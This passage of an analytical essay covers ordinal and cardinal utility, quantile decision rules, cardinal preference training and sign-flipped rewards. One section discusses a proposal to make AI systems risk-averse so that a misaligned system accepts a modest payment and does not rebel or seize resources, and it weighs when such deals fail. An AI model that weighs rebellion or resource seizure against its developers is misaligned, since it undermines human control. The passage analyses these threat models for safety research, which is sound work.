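EU = u(A) + P(B or better)·(u(B) − u(A)) + P(C)·(u(C) − u(B)).

Expected utility equals u(A), the utility of the worst outcome, plus each further step up in utility multiplied by the probability of getting an outcome at least that good. Every step is positive, so raising any of these probabilities raises expected utility. The same formula works for any number of outcomes.

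If neither option dominates the other, some change of scale reverses the comparison. When M offers a better chance than L of reaching some outcome or better, a scale that makes the step up to that outcome large enough relative to the other steps gives M the higher expected value. The sure B and the even chance of A or C are such a pair, because B is sure to avoid A but only the gamble can reach C. Han expects clear cases of dominance to be rare in real life, in which case a ranking alone can't settle most risky choices.

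Han considered choosing between two lotteries by a vote, in which they are compared percentile by percentile and the one that does better at more than half of the percentiles wins. The vote uses only the ranking, but Han found that it can cycle. For example, suppose nine outcomes are ranked from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three lotteries each give one of three outcomes with equal probability: X gives 1, 5 or 9, Y gives 3, 4 or 8, and Z gives 2, 6 or 7. X beats Y in the middle and at the top, Y beats Z at the bottom and the top, and Z beats X at the bottom and in the middle.

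### Rules that need only a ranking

An agent can avoid the circle by comparing lotteries by a single outcome from each. The oldest rule of this kind is maximin, which chooses the lottery with the best worst outcome. *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, working paper 1986, journal article 1988) generalizes the idea to any quantile. The α-quantile is the first outcome, counting from the worst, at which the cumulative probability reaches α, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. A quantile maximizer picks the lottery whose α-quantile is best.

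Choosing the lottery with the highest α-quantile requires only the ranking of the outcomes and their probabilities. Relabelling the outcomes with an increasing function φ changes neither, so the cumulative probability reaches α at the same outcome as before, and the new quantile is φ of the old one. Because φ preserves order, the same lottery still has the highest quantile.

Manski pairs this with a "utility mass" rule, which maximizes the probability of doing better than some fixed outcome. For example, a chess program that maximizes its chance of winning is maximizing its chance of doing better than a draw. Manski also shows that an agent without a cardinal scale can still have an attitude to risk. He defines one lottery as riskier than another if it has more probability at both the bad end and the good end. By this definition, the even chance of A or C is riskier than B. A quantile maximizer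 with a higher α is more willing to take such risks.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derives the quantile rule from axioms about choice and treats maximin as its lowest extreme, with α = 0. Maximax, the other extreme, ranks lotteries only by their best possible outcomes. She notes that a maximin agent would neither invest nor drive, because of unlikely disasters, and that intermediate quantiles avoid this problem. Rostek also reports a 2009 theorem by the economist Christopher Chambers that the quantile rules are essentially the only rules that use only the ranking and never prefer a dominated lottery. The theorem presumably does not cover the utility mass rule, because that rule uses one outcome as a threshold, which a ranking alone does not supply.

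A drawback of choosing by a quantile is that it ignores where B lies between A and C. If a gamble gives C with probability p and A otherwise, its α-quantile is C when p exceeds 1 − α, and A otherwise. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to B exactly when p exceeds 1 − α. An expected-utility maximizer requires a higher p when B is better, whereas a quantile maximizer uses the same break-even probability, 1 − α, for all n − 2 intermediate outcomes.

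Maximizing the median can also miss clear improvements. An even chance of A or C dominates an even chance of A or B, but both have the median A, so a median maximizer is indifferent between them. Manski repairs this by breaking ties with further criteria in a fixed order. Even with this repair, maximizing the median violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A median maximizer prefers B for certain to an even chance of A or C. Suppose a coin toss replaces each option with C half the time. The first option becomes an even chance of B or C, with median B, and the second becomes a quarter chance of A and three quarters of C, with median C. The preference reverses, although the coin toss treats both options alike.

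Theorists disagree about whether the violation is a defect. Manski reports that some consider any departure from expected utility irrational, while he regards expected utility and his own two rules as three possible ways to behave rationally. Rostek says quantiles suit outcomes that come only as ranked categories, such as careers or letter grades, but are unsuitable when the spread of outcomes is a concern. An observer who knows only the ranking can't assume that the agent uses one of these rules, because the ranking doesn't determine which rule the agent uses or with what α.

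### A safe share or a gamble for everything

Suppose an AI system wants resources because they help it achieve its final goal, whatever that is. It can accept a guaranteed amount or try to seize all resources, with an even chance of success and nothing if it fails. All the utility functions below rank more resources above fewer.

| Utility of resources | Guaranteed amount as good as the gamble |
|---|---|
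| r, the share of all resources | half of everything |
| r² | about 71 per cent of everything |
| √r | a quarter of everything |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars | about $69 |
| ln r | none: any amount above zero is better |

A system that maximizes its median outcome would give up the gamble for any guaranteed payment, but at a 51 per cent chance of success it would go ahead unless the payment matched everything it could win. A more cautious system that maximizes its 5th percentile is hard to bargain with for another reason. If it assigns a 90 per cent chance to a promise of payment being kept, it is indifferent between that promise and a hopeless rebellion, since both leave it with nothing at the 5th percentile.

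Forethought builds a safety proposal on the differences in the table. Developers can't be sure that an AI system will have the goals they intended. They should therefore also train it to be risk-averse in resources, so that a system with the wrong goals would rather take modest pay than rebel. The recommended utility function is the one with constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose that rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that the system thinks there is a 51 per cent chance of receiving a promised payment x. Cooperation is as good as rebellion when

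0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) = 0.5,

which gives x = 100·ln 51, or about $393. A system with linear utility would want about 98 per cent of all resources for the same promise.

The proposal aims to change the scale of the system's goal and is compatible with almost any ranking of final aims. Forethought's usual example is a system whose goal is to make paperclips. If each unit of resources makes one paperclip and the system's utility is linear in paperclips, its utility is also linear in resources. A rational and well-informed system that is risk-averse in resources must therefore value paperclips on a curved scale. Forethought conjectures that training for risk aversion would curve that scale rather than make the system irrational or ignorant, which would hurt its performance elsewhere.

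Several objections concern the shape of the curve. The recommended utility never exceeds 1, so no payment can deter a system that thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. Forethought accepts this limitation for extremely powerful systems and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Too much curvature is also a problem, because a very risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a probability of 51 per cent. The curve is also very steep for losses, so a system that cared only about human welfare might refuse a plan that would almost certainly do great good but carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought grants that such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates, and advises against combining this risk attitude with unconstrained welfare maximization.

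Another worry is that a capable system would come to see its preferences as foolish, since it prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Forethought replies that these preferences satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so the standard arguments against inconsistent agents don't apply. The reply seems right about consistency, since the conditions make the agent's choices consistent on whatever scale it has, but they don't favour one increasing scale over another.

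I find the objection from limited evidence harder to answer.

Developers can train and test only on small gambles, so they can measure the curvature of the utility function over only a small part of its range. Take a system whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w) up to $1,000 and then continues as a straight line with the slope it had at $1,000. It makes the recommended choice in every gamble with prizes up to $1,000. Yet a trillion dollars is worth about 450,000 times as much to it as the first thousand, so it would gamble on rebellion at very poor odds. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but admits that a large gap remains between such tests and a real chance at world domination. It hopes that a simple utility function will generalize better than a complicated one.

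Dhoot and colleagues tested how well a description of the desired character can instil this scale. Because "risk-averse" is vague, their description also gives the formula, with α = 0.01. They trained four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on open-ended questions about risky decisions, teaching each to answer like a copy of itself that had the description in its instructions. They kept two-option menus with numerical probabilities out of the training and used them for the evaluation. When they changed the evaluation's format, the best Qwen models trained this way made the choice that fits the formula in 90 and 95 per cent of cases, against 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the standard format. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the standard format did as well or better.

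The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. It had learned to avoid risk, but not how much risk to avoid. All four models also preferred immediate rewards more strongly after the training.

Current models differ in their attitudes to risk even without such training. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The GPT-4.1 figure would fit a utility of roughly x^0.71. The paper counts 9.49 as perfect neutrality, presumably because a neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and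 Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and refused to choose many times.

These results don't quite amount to a utility scale. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that their gambles can't distinguish someone who takes a small sure sum because they dislike risk from someone who takes it because a larger sum would be of little extra use. All the gambles also had even odds, so we can't tell from them how a model would treat a very small chance of an enormous prize.

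## What happens when values are added across aims, time steps or cases?

An agent that never gambles may still need more than a ranking, because it may have to add values. A traveller weighs the price of a train against its duration, a reinforcement learner sums the rewards of successive steps, and a company comparing two chatbots sums their performance over thousands of conversations. Applying a strictly increasing φ to each term before adding can reverse these choices, whereas applying it to the total changes none of them if the agent knows exactly what each option leads to.

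### Trading one aim against another

Let U(x, y) be the value an agent places on x units of one good and y units of another. Combinations with the same U form an indifference curve. The ratio of partial derivatives U_x/U_y is the rate of exchange, meaning the amount of y the agent would give up per unit of x, for a small increase in x. Applying φ to U as a whole leaves the indifference curves where they were, because combinations that were equally good remain equally good. It also leaves the rate of exchange unchanged, since this is the same ratio of marginal utilities that φ left unchanged for the shopper with a fixed budget.

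Now suppose that x and y are the values of two separate aims and that the agent maximizes x + y. If an observer rescales each aim before adding, the total becomes φ(x) + ψ(y) and the rate of exchange becomes φ′(x)/ψ′(y). This equals the old rate everywhere only if φ and ψ are straight lines with the same slope. Let one option give the two aims the values 1 and 9, let another give both aims the value 4, and apply the same function to both aims:

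| Scale for each aim | Total for (1, 9) | Total for (4, 4) | Choice | Rate of exchange at (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 10 | 8 | (1, 9) | 1 |
| √g | 4 | 4 | indifferent | 3 |
| ln g | 2.20 | 2.77 | (4, 4) | 9 |
| g² | 82 | 32 | (1, 9) | 1/9 |

At (1, 9), an agent that adds square roots would trade the second aim for the first at a rate of three units to one, while an agent that adds the plain values would trade them one to one. An agent that adds logarithms in effect maximizes the product of the two values, since ln x + ln y = ln(xy), so it chooses (4, 4) because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. Taking the square root of the finished total gives 3.16 for (1, 9) and 2.83 for (4, 4), so the agent still chooses (1, 9).

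Even a change of unit can reverse the choice if it affects only one aim. Doubling the values of the first aim changes the total for (1, 9) from 10 to 11 and the total for (4, 4) from 8 to 12. An observer who knows each aim only on its own interval scale can't predict the trade-off, because the two scales may have different units. The zero points don't affect the choice, because adding 5 to every value of the first aim adds 5 to both totals.

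Some comparisons hold for every pair of scales φ and ψ. An option that is at least as good on both aims and better on one always has the higher total. If the observer also knows that a single scale applies to both aims, then (9, 2) has a higher total than (1, 8) on every increasing scale, because 9 is greater than 8 and 2 is greater than 1. With separate scales, (1, 8) can have the higher total, because the second aim's unit may be so large that going from 2 to 8 outweighs the loss from 9 to 1 on the first.

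### Rewards over time

Suppose an agent can choose between rewards of 1 and then 9, or rewards of 4 and then 4. Without discounting, the returns are the totals in the table. Each total is twice the expected utility, on the same scale, of the even gamble between A and C, or of B for certain, because a sum over two steps gives each reward a weight of 1 and an even gamble gives each a weight of ½.

The match holds for any number of steps and any discount factor. Dividing the return by the sum of its weights gives

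G / (1 + γ + γ² + …) = p₀·r₀ + p₁·r₁ + p₂·r₂ + …, where pₜ = γᵗ / (1 + γ + γ² + …).

The weights pₜ are positive and add up to 1, so the right-hand side has the form of an expected utility. With two steps and γ = 0.9, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47. Choosing between courses of equal length is mathematically the same as choosing between lotteries over single rewards, even though the agent faces no uncertainty. A ranking of rewards is therefore not enough for a deterministic task with several steps.

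Under g, the break-even probability of ⅜ becomes the break-even share of steps spent in C, with the rest in A. Three steps in C and five in A give a total reward of 27 + 5 = 32, the same as eight steps in B. On the square-root scale, the mixture totals 14 and the eight steps in B total 16. With discounting, the order of the rewards also matters. On the square-root scale with γ = 0.9, A then C totals 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, B then B totals 3.8, and C then A totals 3.9.

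Football tables show the same effect. Suppose that after 20 matches one club has ten wins, five draws and five losses, and another has twelve wins and eight losses. With two points for a win and one for a draw, the first club leads by 25 points to 24. With three points for a win, the second leads by 36 to 35, although a win still ranks above a draw and a draw above a loss.

It therefore matters whether an observer has recovered the reward or the return. A ranking of returns, each covering a whole course of action, is enough to determine choices without uncertainty, and it can even reveal something about the spacing of the rewards within those courses. A ranking of the rewards at each step does not determine whether the agent would take steady moderate rewards or accept poor ones to get a very good one.

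### When the zero point matters

Moving the zero of the scale never changes a choice between lotteries, but it can change a choice between courses of action that differ in length. Without discounting, adding b to every reward raises the return of a T-step course by T·b. The order stays the same if all courses take T steps, but if some are longer, a positive b raises their returns more and can change which course ranks first.

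Suppose an agent can spend one step in C and finish, or spend three steps in B. Under g, the returns are 9 and 12, so it takes the longer course. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes them 7 and 6, and the agent prefers to finish early. The switch comes when b satisfies

9 + b = 12 + 3b, and so b = −1.5.

In an extreme case, an agent earns the same reward at every step. If the reward is 1, it tries to keep the episode going as long as possible. If the reward is −1, it tries to end the episode as soon as possible, and if the reward is 0, it has no preference about the episode's length.

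A curved φ usually changes which outcomes have value zero, as well as the spacing between values. The logarithm changes the value of a step in A from 1 to 0, so a hundred steps in A add up to 100 under g but to 0 under ln g. A single step in C has value 9 under g and about 2.2 under ln g, so it is worse than the hundred steps in A under g but better under ln g.

One can give zero a meaning by treating a finished episode as one that continues forever with rewards of zero. A reward of zero is then as good as being finished. Once zero is fixed this way, the only harmless change is a change of unit, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, so the reward needs a ratio scale in Stevens's terms. One cannot tell from a ranking of A, B and C which of them, if any, is as good as stopping.

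The zero again makes no difference in some other problems. If no course of action ever ends and γ is below 1, adding b to every reward adds the same amount, b/(1 − γ), to every return, which is 10b for γ = 0.9. An agent that maximizes its average reward per step is also unaffected, since every average rises by b. In a football league, an extra point for every match played would leave the final table in the same order, but it could reorder the table in February, when some clubs have played fewer matches than others.

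### Adding over prompts

Developers face a similar addition when they train a language model, because a change that improves its answers to some prompts often worsens its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the usual training data can't settle such conflicts. These data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward function to these records and trains the model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the records, without a separate reward function. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a DPO run and found that 27 ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

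In their illustration, model A removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, A's total is higher by 99.6.

The paper's main theorem is that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can find the best available model for every preference and every set of models. Two models that differ on only two prompts are enough to prove this. The first model is better on prompt 1, and the second is better on prompt 2. One developer values the gain on prompt 1 at 3 and the gain on prompt 2 at 1. Another values them at 1 and 3. Both prefer the same response to each prompt, so they supply identical comparisons, however many they make. An algorithm must therefore return the same model to both (or the same random choice between the two), and it can't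 be right for both.

Whitfill and Slocum say the data lack cardinal information, but their proof establishes something stronger. The two developers can agree on every gamble among the responses to a single prompt and still disagree about the models. Asking about gambles within each prompt would give an interval scale for that prompt, and the proof would still hold. The data lack a common unit across prompts, as in the case where doubling one aim reversed the choice.

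A second result describes how much freedom remains once the developer's preferences over whole models are known. Let r(x, y) be the value of response y to prompt x, and let a model's value be the sum over prompts of its expected r. Two functions r₁ and r₂ rank all models alike exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The factor a must be the same for all prompts, but each prompt may have its own offset b(x). If both totals rank all models alike, some increasing function turns the second total into the first. Both totals are also linear, in that a model that mixes the responses of two others in some proportion has a total that mixes theirs in the same proportion. As with lotteries, the increasing function must then be affine, with slope a. Subtracting a times the second total from the first therefore leaves the same number for every model. Changing the response to a single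 prompt can't change this number, so r₁ − a·r₂ depends only on the prompt. The separate offsets don't affect the ranking because every model answers every prompt exactly once, just as a new zero doesn't affect it when all episodes have the same length.

The additive form depends on von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, applied to mixtures of models. A developer who wants consistent answers violates this condition. Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of two phrasings of a question, and the developer only wants the answers to match. The value of one answer then depends on the other, so no sum over prompts can represent the developer's preference.

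### Asking people for amounts of money

To get a common unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to receive the better of two responses instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, taken from Anthropic's conversation data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is, and the better one was slightly more formal and informative. The labelers reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better response.

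Whitfill and Slocum also altered DPO so that training aims to match the difference between two responses' implied rewards to the stated amount. On held-out pairs, this cardinal version predicted the amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than ordinary DPO, which gets its scale from the Bradley–Terry model's link between choice frequencies and reward differences.

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment tests adding values across prompts most directly. It used pairs of models that differ on just three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Cardinal DPO chose the model that the labeler preferred in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, against 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. The methods chose differently in 48 cases, of which Cardinal DPO was right in 44 and ordinary DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either choice counts as right when the labeler is indifferent, which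 implies 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, where the labeler had a clear preference, Cardinal DPO was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times. The result may somewhat overstate Cardinal DPO's advantage, since Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

The second experiment replaced people with a reward model, a program that scores responses, and treated its scores as the true values. Ordinary DPO used only which response scored higher, while cardinal DPO also used the size of the gap. Mistral-7B, a small open model, ended with a 50 per cent higher average score when trained with cardinal DPO than with ordinary DPO. It also did better after 2,000 steps of cardinal DPO than after more than 14,000 steps of ordinary DPO. The percentage is meaningful because zero on this scale is the model's score before this training, so it compares two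 improvements. The test favours cardinal DPO, which received noise-free information about the quantity used to grade it.

The third experiment used the human amounts and the same small model.

| Measure (per cent) | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the response that the person preferred | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
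| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8 | 5.9 |

The pattern fits the theory. The methods are almost level when every pair counts equally, and cardinal DPO does better where more is at stake and worse on style. But the gains are small, both models lose more than nine out of ten Arena-Hard comparisons, and the paper gives no error bars for this experiment. The advantage also varies with β, a setting that limits how far training can move the model. On the measure weighted by stated amounts, cardinal DPO leads by 28 points at β = 0.01, by 4 at 0.1 and by 5 at 0.25. At β = 0.25, both methods pick the preferred response only 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is not reliable, and it may not carry over to much larger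 models.

Using money adds further assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, the amounts lead to the best model if utility is linear in money, so that five dollars are worth exactly five times as much as one dollar. This seems reasonable for the small sums involved. The labelers also only stated amounts and never paid them. Whitfill and Slocum defend this with research in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts. Their uniqueness result suggests a more exact test, which is whether people overstate every amount by the same factor. That would only change the scale factor a and do no harm, but overstating more for safety than for style would change the trade-offs.

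Their method of combining the labelers' amounts is harder to defend. They divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying r by a constant changes nothing. The uniqueness result permits this only when the constant is the same for all prompts. Because only one labeler judged each training example, the division multiplied different prompts by different constants. It may still help if labelers differ mainly in how freely they name large sums. But if one labeler happened to receive more important prompts than the others, it removes some of the information that the amounts were meant to supply. On a small set that several people judged, the labelers agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

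### Averages over people

An average over people has the same structure as a sum over prompts. Suppose two patients would both be in state B without treatment, and treatment moves one to A and the other to C. Their average value with treatment equals the expected value of the even gamble between A and C, so treatment raises the average under g, leaves it unchanged under √g and lowers it under ln g.

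For this reason, Volfovsky, Airoldi and Rubin (2015), in *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes*, reject average effects for outcomes such as pain recorded as none, mild or severe. The problem doesn't arise with only two categories, because the average is then a proportion. With more, statisticians often assume that a continuous hidden variable Z lies behind the categories and estimate the average change in Z. Volfovsky and colleagues reply that the data don't fix the unit of Z, so an average effect and one five times as large mean the same thing for the observed categories. A wrong unit doesn't change the sign of the effect, but a curved scale can, as the two patients show.

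They recommend asking, for people who would be in a given category without the treatment, what the median category would be with it. An answer might be that patients with severe pain would typically have mild pain if treated. This needs no scale, but the answer depends on assumptions about how the two outcomes are related, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. To test whether a treatment has any effect at all, they measure the total variation distance between the two distributions of outcomes. In an American survey, the distance between the education levels of people with and without college-educated parents was 0.804, while 10,000 random reshufflings gave at most 0.413. This measure ignores the order of the categories, so it can detect a difference without indicating which group did better.

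Surveys of happiness have provoked the longest dispute over averages of ordinal answers. In the General Social Survey, Americans describe themselves as very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average. Researchers commonly assume that happiness h follows a normal distribution in each group. If the groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the average of e^(ch) in each group is exp(cμ + ½c²σ²), and the two averages are equal when

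c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

For example, if the means are 1 and 0.5 and the variances are 1 and 2, c is 1. Under any larger c, the second group has the higher average, because e^(ch) stretches the top of the scale and the second group has more people there. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, c is negative, and a scale that stretches the bottom reverses the ranking. The ranking stays the same under all of these scales only if the variances are exactly equal.

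In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this method to nine well-known findings, including the U-shaped relation between age and happiness and the effects of marriage and disability. One of the nine is the Easterlin paradox, which holds that economic growth does not make a country happier over time. In American data, the average and the spread of happiness both fell slightly as income per person rose. Stretching the bottom of the scale therefore makes the relation between income and happiness more positive. The relation rises above zero once c goes below about −0.68, but reaches statistical significance at the 5 per cent level only at c = −2.25. Bond and Lang compare such skewed distributions with those of American income and wealth, and see no reason to consider them less valid than a normal distribution. Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether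 different groups report happiness on the same scale, and they rejected this every time.

### Which scales are plausible?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, explain the reversals by effects that differ across the distribution. Each unit increase in the logarithm of income per person was associated with a fall of 0.054 in the share of "very happy" Americans and a fall of 0.025 in the share of "not too happy" ones. If the two steps on the scale are equal, average happiness falls as income rises. If the step up from "not too happy" is more than 2.11 times the step up to "very happy", average happiness rises with income. However, when an effect has the same sign at every cut between categories, no relabelling can reverse it. This is again first-order stochastic dominance, applied to shares of people instead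 of probabilities.

Kaiser and Vendrik grant that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible. But even when they treated "pretty happy" and "very happy" as equally good, the labelling most favourable to growth, the positive relation had a p-value of 0.13. Bond and Lang found a significant relation in their appendix because they also let happiness vary within each category, which Kaiser and Vendrik regard as speculation. Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that people use response scales roughly linearly. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all variables of interest. In a revised version of the paper, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) soften this claim to cover a wide range of demographic variables.

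The argument about plausibility long lacked a measure of how unusual a scale has to be, until Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) proposed one in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. Their measure, C, is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. It runs from 0 for equal gaps to 1 for a scale with a single jump. They asked people in the United States and Britain to arrange the numbers 0 to 10 on a line to match how they had used them in a question about life satisfaction, and the average C was 0.174. In a different test, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in real units, and the ratings implied a C of about 0.14.

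By the same formula, the ratio of 2.11 in the Easterlin example corresponds to a C of about 0.36, roughly twice the average of 0.174 from the life satisfaction task. That task used eleven options, and Kaiser and Vendrik believe that people depart further from linearity with only three. The average of 0.174 is also less reassuring than it may seem, since leaving the markers in random positions gives a C of about 0.3.

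Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 published and unpublished estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60 per cent of the estimates change sign under some increasing scale, and about 25 per cent change sign under a scale with a C in the plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20. Most of the estimates concern control variables that the original papers never discussed. Plausible scales reverse almost none of the estimates that were significant at the 5 per cent level and on which the papers based their conclusions. The critics are therefore right that a bare ranking often leaves the direction of an effect unsettled, but most of the findings that people cite keep their direction under plausible scales, as the defenders argue.

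The defence depends on evidence that survey respondents seem to treat equally spaced numbers as roughly equal steps. A goal variable that an algorithm recovers up to an unknown φ has no such convention, so there is no comparable reason to consider some versions of it more plausible than others.

Even in surveys, the trade-offs depend much more on the choice of scale than the signs do. Economists divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of log income to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. For a single person, this ratio is a rate of exchange that would not change if that person's satisfaction were rescaled. But the estimates average effects over people at different points on the scale, and a curved φ gives those people different weights. Across nine papers, the average ratio ranges from −2 to −5 under plausible scales. In Gallup data on 1.2 million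 Americans, if the steps on the scale are equal, an unemployed person with the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. Scales with a C of up to 0.20 give figures from $186,000 to $312,000. If any increasing scale is allowed, the lower bound drops to about $80,000, and the upper bound exceeds the total amount of money in the world.

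## What follows if the sign of the goal variable is unknown?

An agent that maximizes −g is minimizing g, because −g(x) > −g(y) exactly when g(x) < g(y). If g gives A, B and C the values 1, 4 and 9, an agent with goal g picks C and an agent with goal −g picks A. If an assistant chooses for the agent and has the sign backwards, it will pick the worst outcome every time, and the agent would do better if the assistant chose at random.

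A wrong sign does more damage than a wrong increasing scale. It reverses every choice among sure outcomes, and every choice between two lotteries when one dominates the other, whereas a wrong increasing scale never changes these choices. Lottery L dominates lottery M, so it is better than M on every increasing scale and worse on every decreasing one.

### What a flip keeps and what it reverses

Suppose the scale of u is known and only its sign is in doubt. The expected value of −u is minus the expected value of u, so two lotteries that tie under u also tie under −u, and if one is strictly better under u, it is strictly worse under −u. Certainty equivalents stay the same, since a sure outcome c with u(c) = EU(L) also satisfies −u(c) = −EU(L). So do rates of exchange, because the two minus signs cancel:

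(−U_x) / (−U_y) = U_x / U_y.

An increasing but curved φ does the opposite. It keeps the direction of every preference between sure outcomes but can alter the rates.

| | Flip, −u | Curved increasing change, φ(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences between sure outcomes | reversed | kept |
| Ties between sure outcomes | kept | kept |
| Ties between lotteries, certainty equivalents | kept | can change |
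| Rate of exchange, if the change applies to each aim separately | kept | can change |

An agent with utility x for x dollars is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so $50 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Changing the utility to √x lowers the certainty equivalent to $25, but the agent still prefers more money to less. Changing it to −√x leaves the certainty equivalent at $25, but the agent now wants as little money as possible. It prefers a sure $10 to the gamble, and the gamble to a sure $50. As the sure amount rises past $25, the agent with utility √x switches from the gamble to the sure amount, while the agent with utility −√x switches from the sure amount to the gamble.

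The Arrow–Pratt measure −u″/u′ is also the same for the utility functions √x and −√x, although only an agent with the first prefers a sure $50 to the gamble. The measure therefore indicates caution only if we already know that the agent prefers more money to less.

### Reversing one aim among several

Reversing only one aim changes the trade-offs. If an agent maximizes x + y, where x and y are the values of two aims, we can see this by comparing three options under each combination of signs.

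| Objective | (1, 9) | (4, 4) | (9, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 8 | 11 | (9, 2) |
| −x − y | −10 | −8 | −11 | (4, 4) |
| −x + y | 8 | 0 | −7 | (1, 9) |
| x − y | −8 | 0 | 7 | (9, 2) |

Reversing both aims reverses the whole ranking and keeps every tie, but reversing only x breaks the ties. For example, (1, 9) and (4, 6) both total 10 under x + y, but they total 8 and 2 under −x + y. The rate of exchange changes from 1 to −1, so the agent now requires extra y to accept more x, whereas before it would have given up y to get more x. The agent may still make the right choice by chance, as it does for x − y in the table. With k aims of unknown sign, there are 2ᵏ possible objectives.

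A programming error once produced a reversal of this kind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned a score r from their picks. The language model then learned to maximize

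R = r − β·log(π/ρ),

where π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model assign to the continuation. The second term, called the KL penalty, keeps the output close to natural language.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text. The remark makes sense if the bug flipped the whole of R, since −R = −r + β·log(π/ρ) pays the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two flips cancelled in that term, leaving

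−r − β·log(π/ρ).

The model therefore learned to write fluent English with negative sentiment. The labelers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler halt such a run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the production line.

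The instruction about explicit text was meant for the bottom of the scale, which a model maximizing r would tend to avoid. If the sign flips, the model aims for the bottom instead. The way a designer marks the worst outcomes therefore largely determines what a reversed agent does, even though it has little effect on an agent that pursues the intended goal.

### Choosing when the sign is in doubt

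Suppose the assistant believes with probability q that the agent's utility is u, and with probability 1 − q that it is −u. If both readings use the same unit, the expected utility of an option is

q·u + (1 − q)·(−u) = (2q − 1)·u.

At q = ½ the factor is zero, so all options tie. Above ½ it is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect which option is best. An assistant that is 51 per cent sure of the sign therefore picks C, as it would if it were certain.

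Doubt does matter if something else is at stake. Let the move from B to C cost 2 units of another aim whose sign is not in doubt. The move is worth 5 units to an agent with goal g, so a certain assistant makes it. At q = 0.6 the expected gain is only 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the assistant stays at B, and it needs q above 0.7 to move. It may also pay to investigate first. For q of at least ½, learning the sign before choosing raises expected utility by

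(1 − q)·(u(C) − u(A)),

which is 4 at even odds and 0.8 at q = 0.9.

All of this assumes that both readings use the same unit. If the reversed reading is −k·u instead, the factor becomes q − (1 − q)·k, and the assistant should pick C only if q exceeds k/(1 + k). With k = 9, it has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the unreversed reading is correct. A ranking does not determine k, just as two separate rankings did not determine how much of one aim a unit of the other was worth.

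If the possible utility functions are curved, the assistant can end up choosing a compromise between them. Suppose the agent's utility is √g with probability 0.95 and −g² with probability 0.05. The expected utilities of A, B and C are then 0.9, 1.1 and −1.2, so the assistant picks B, although neither utility function ranks B first.

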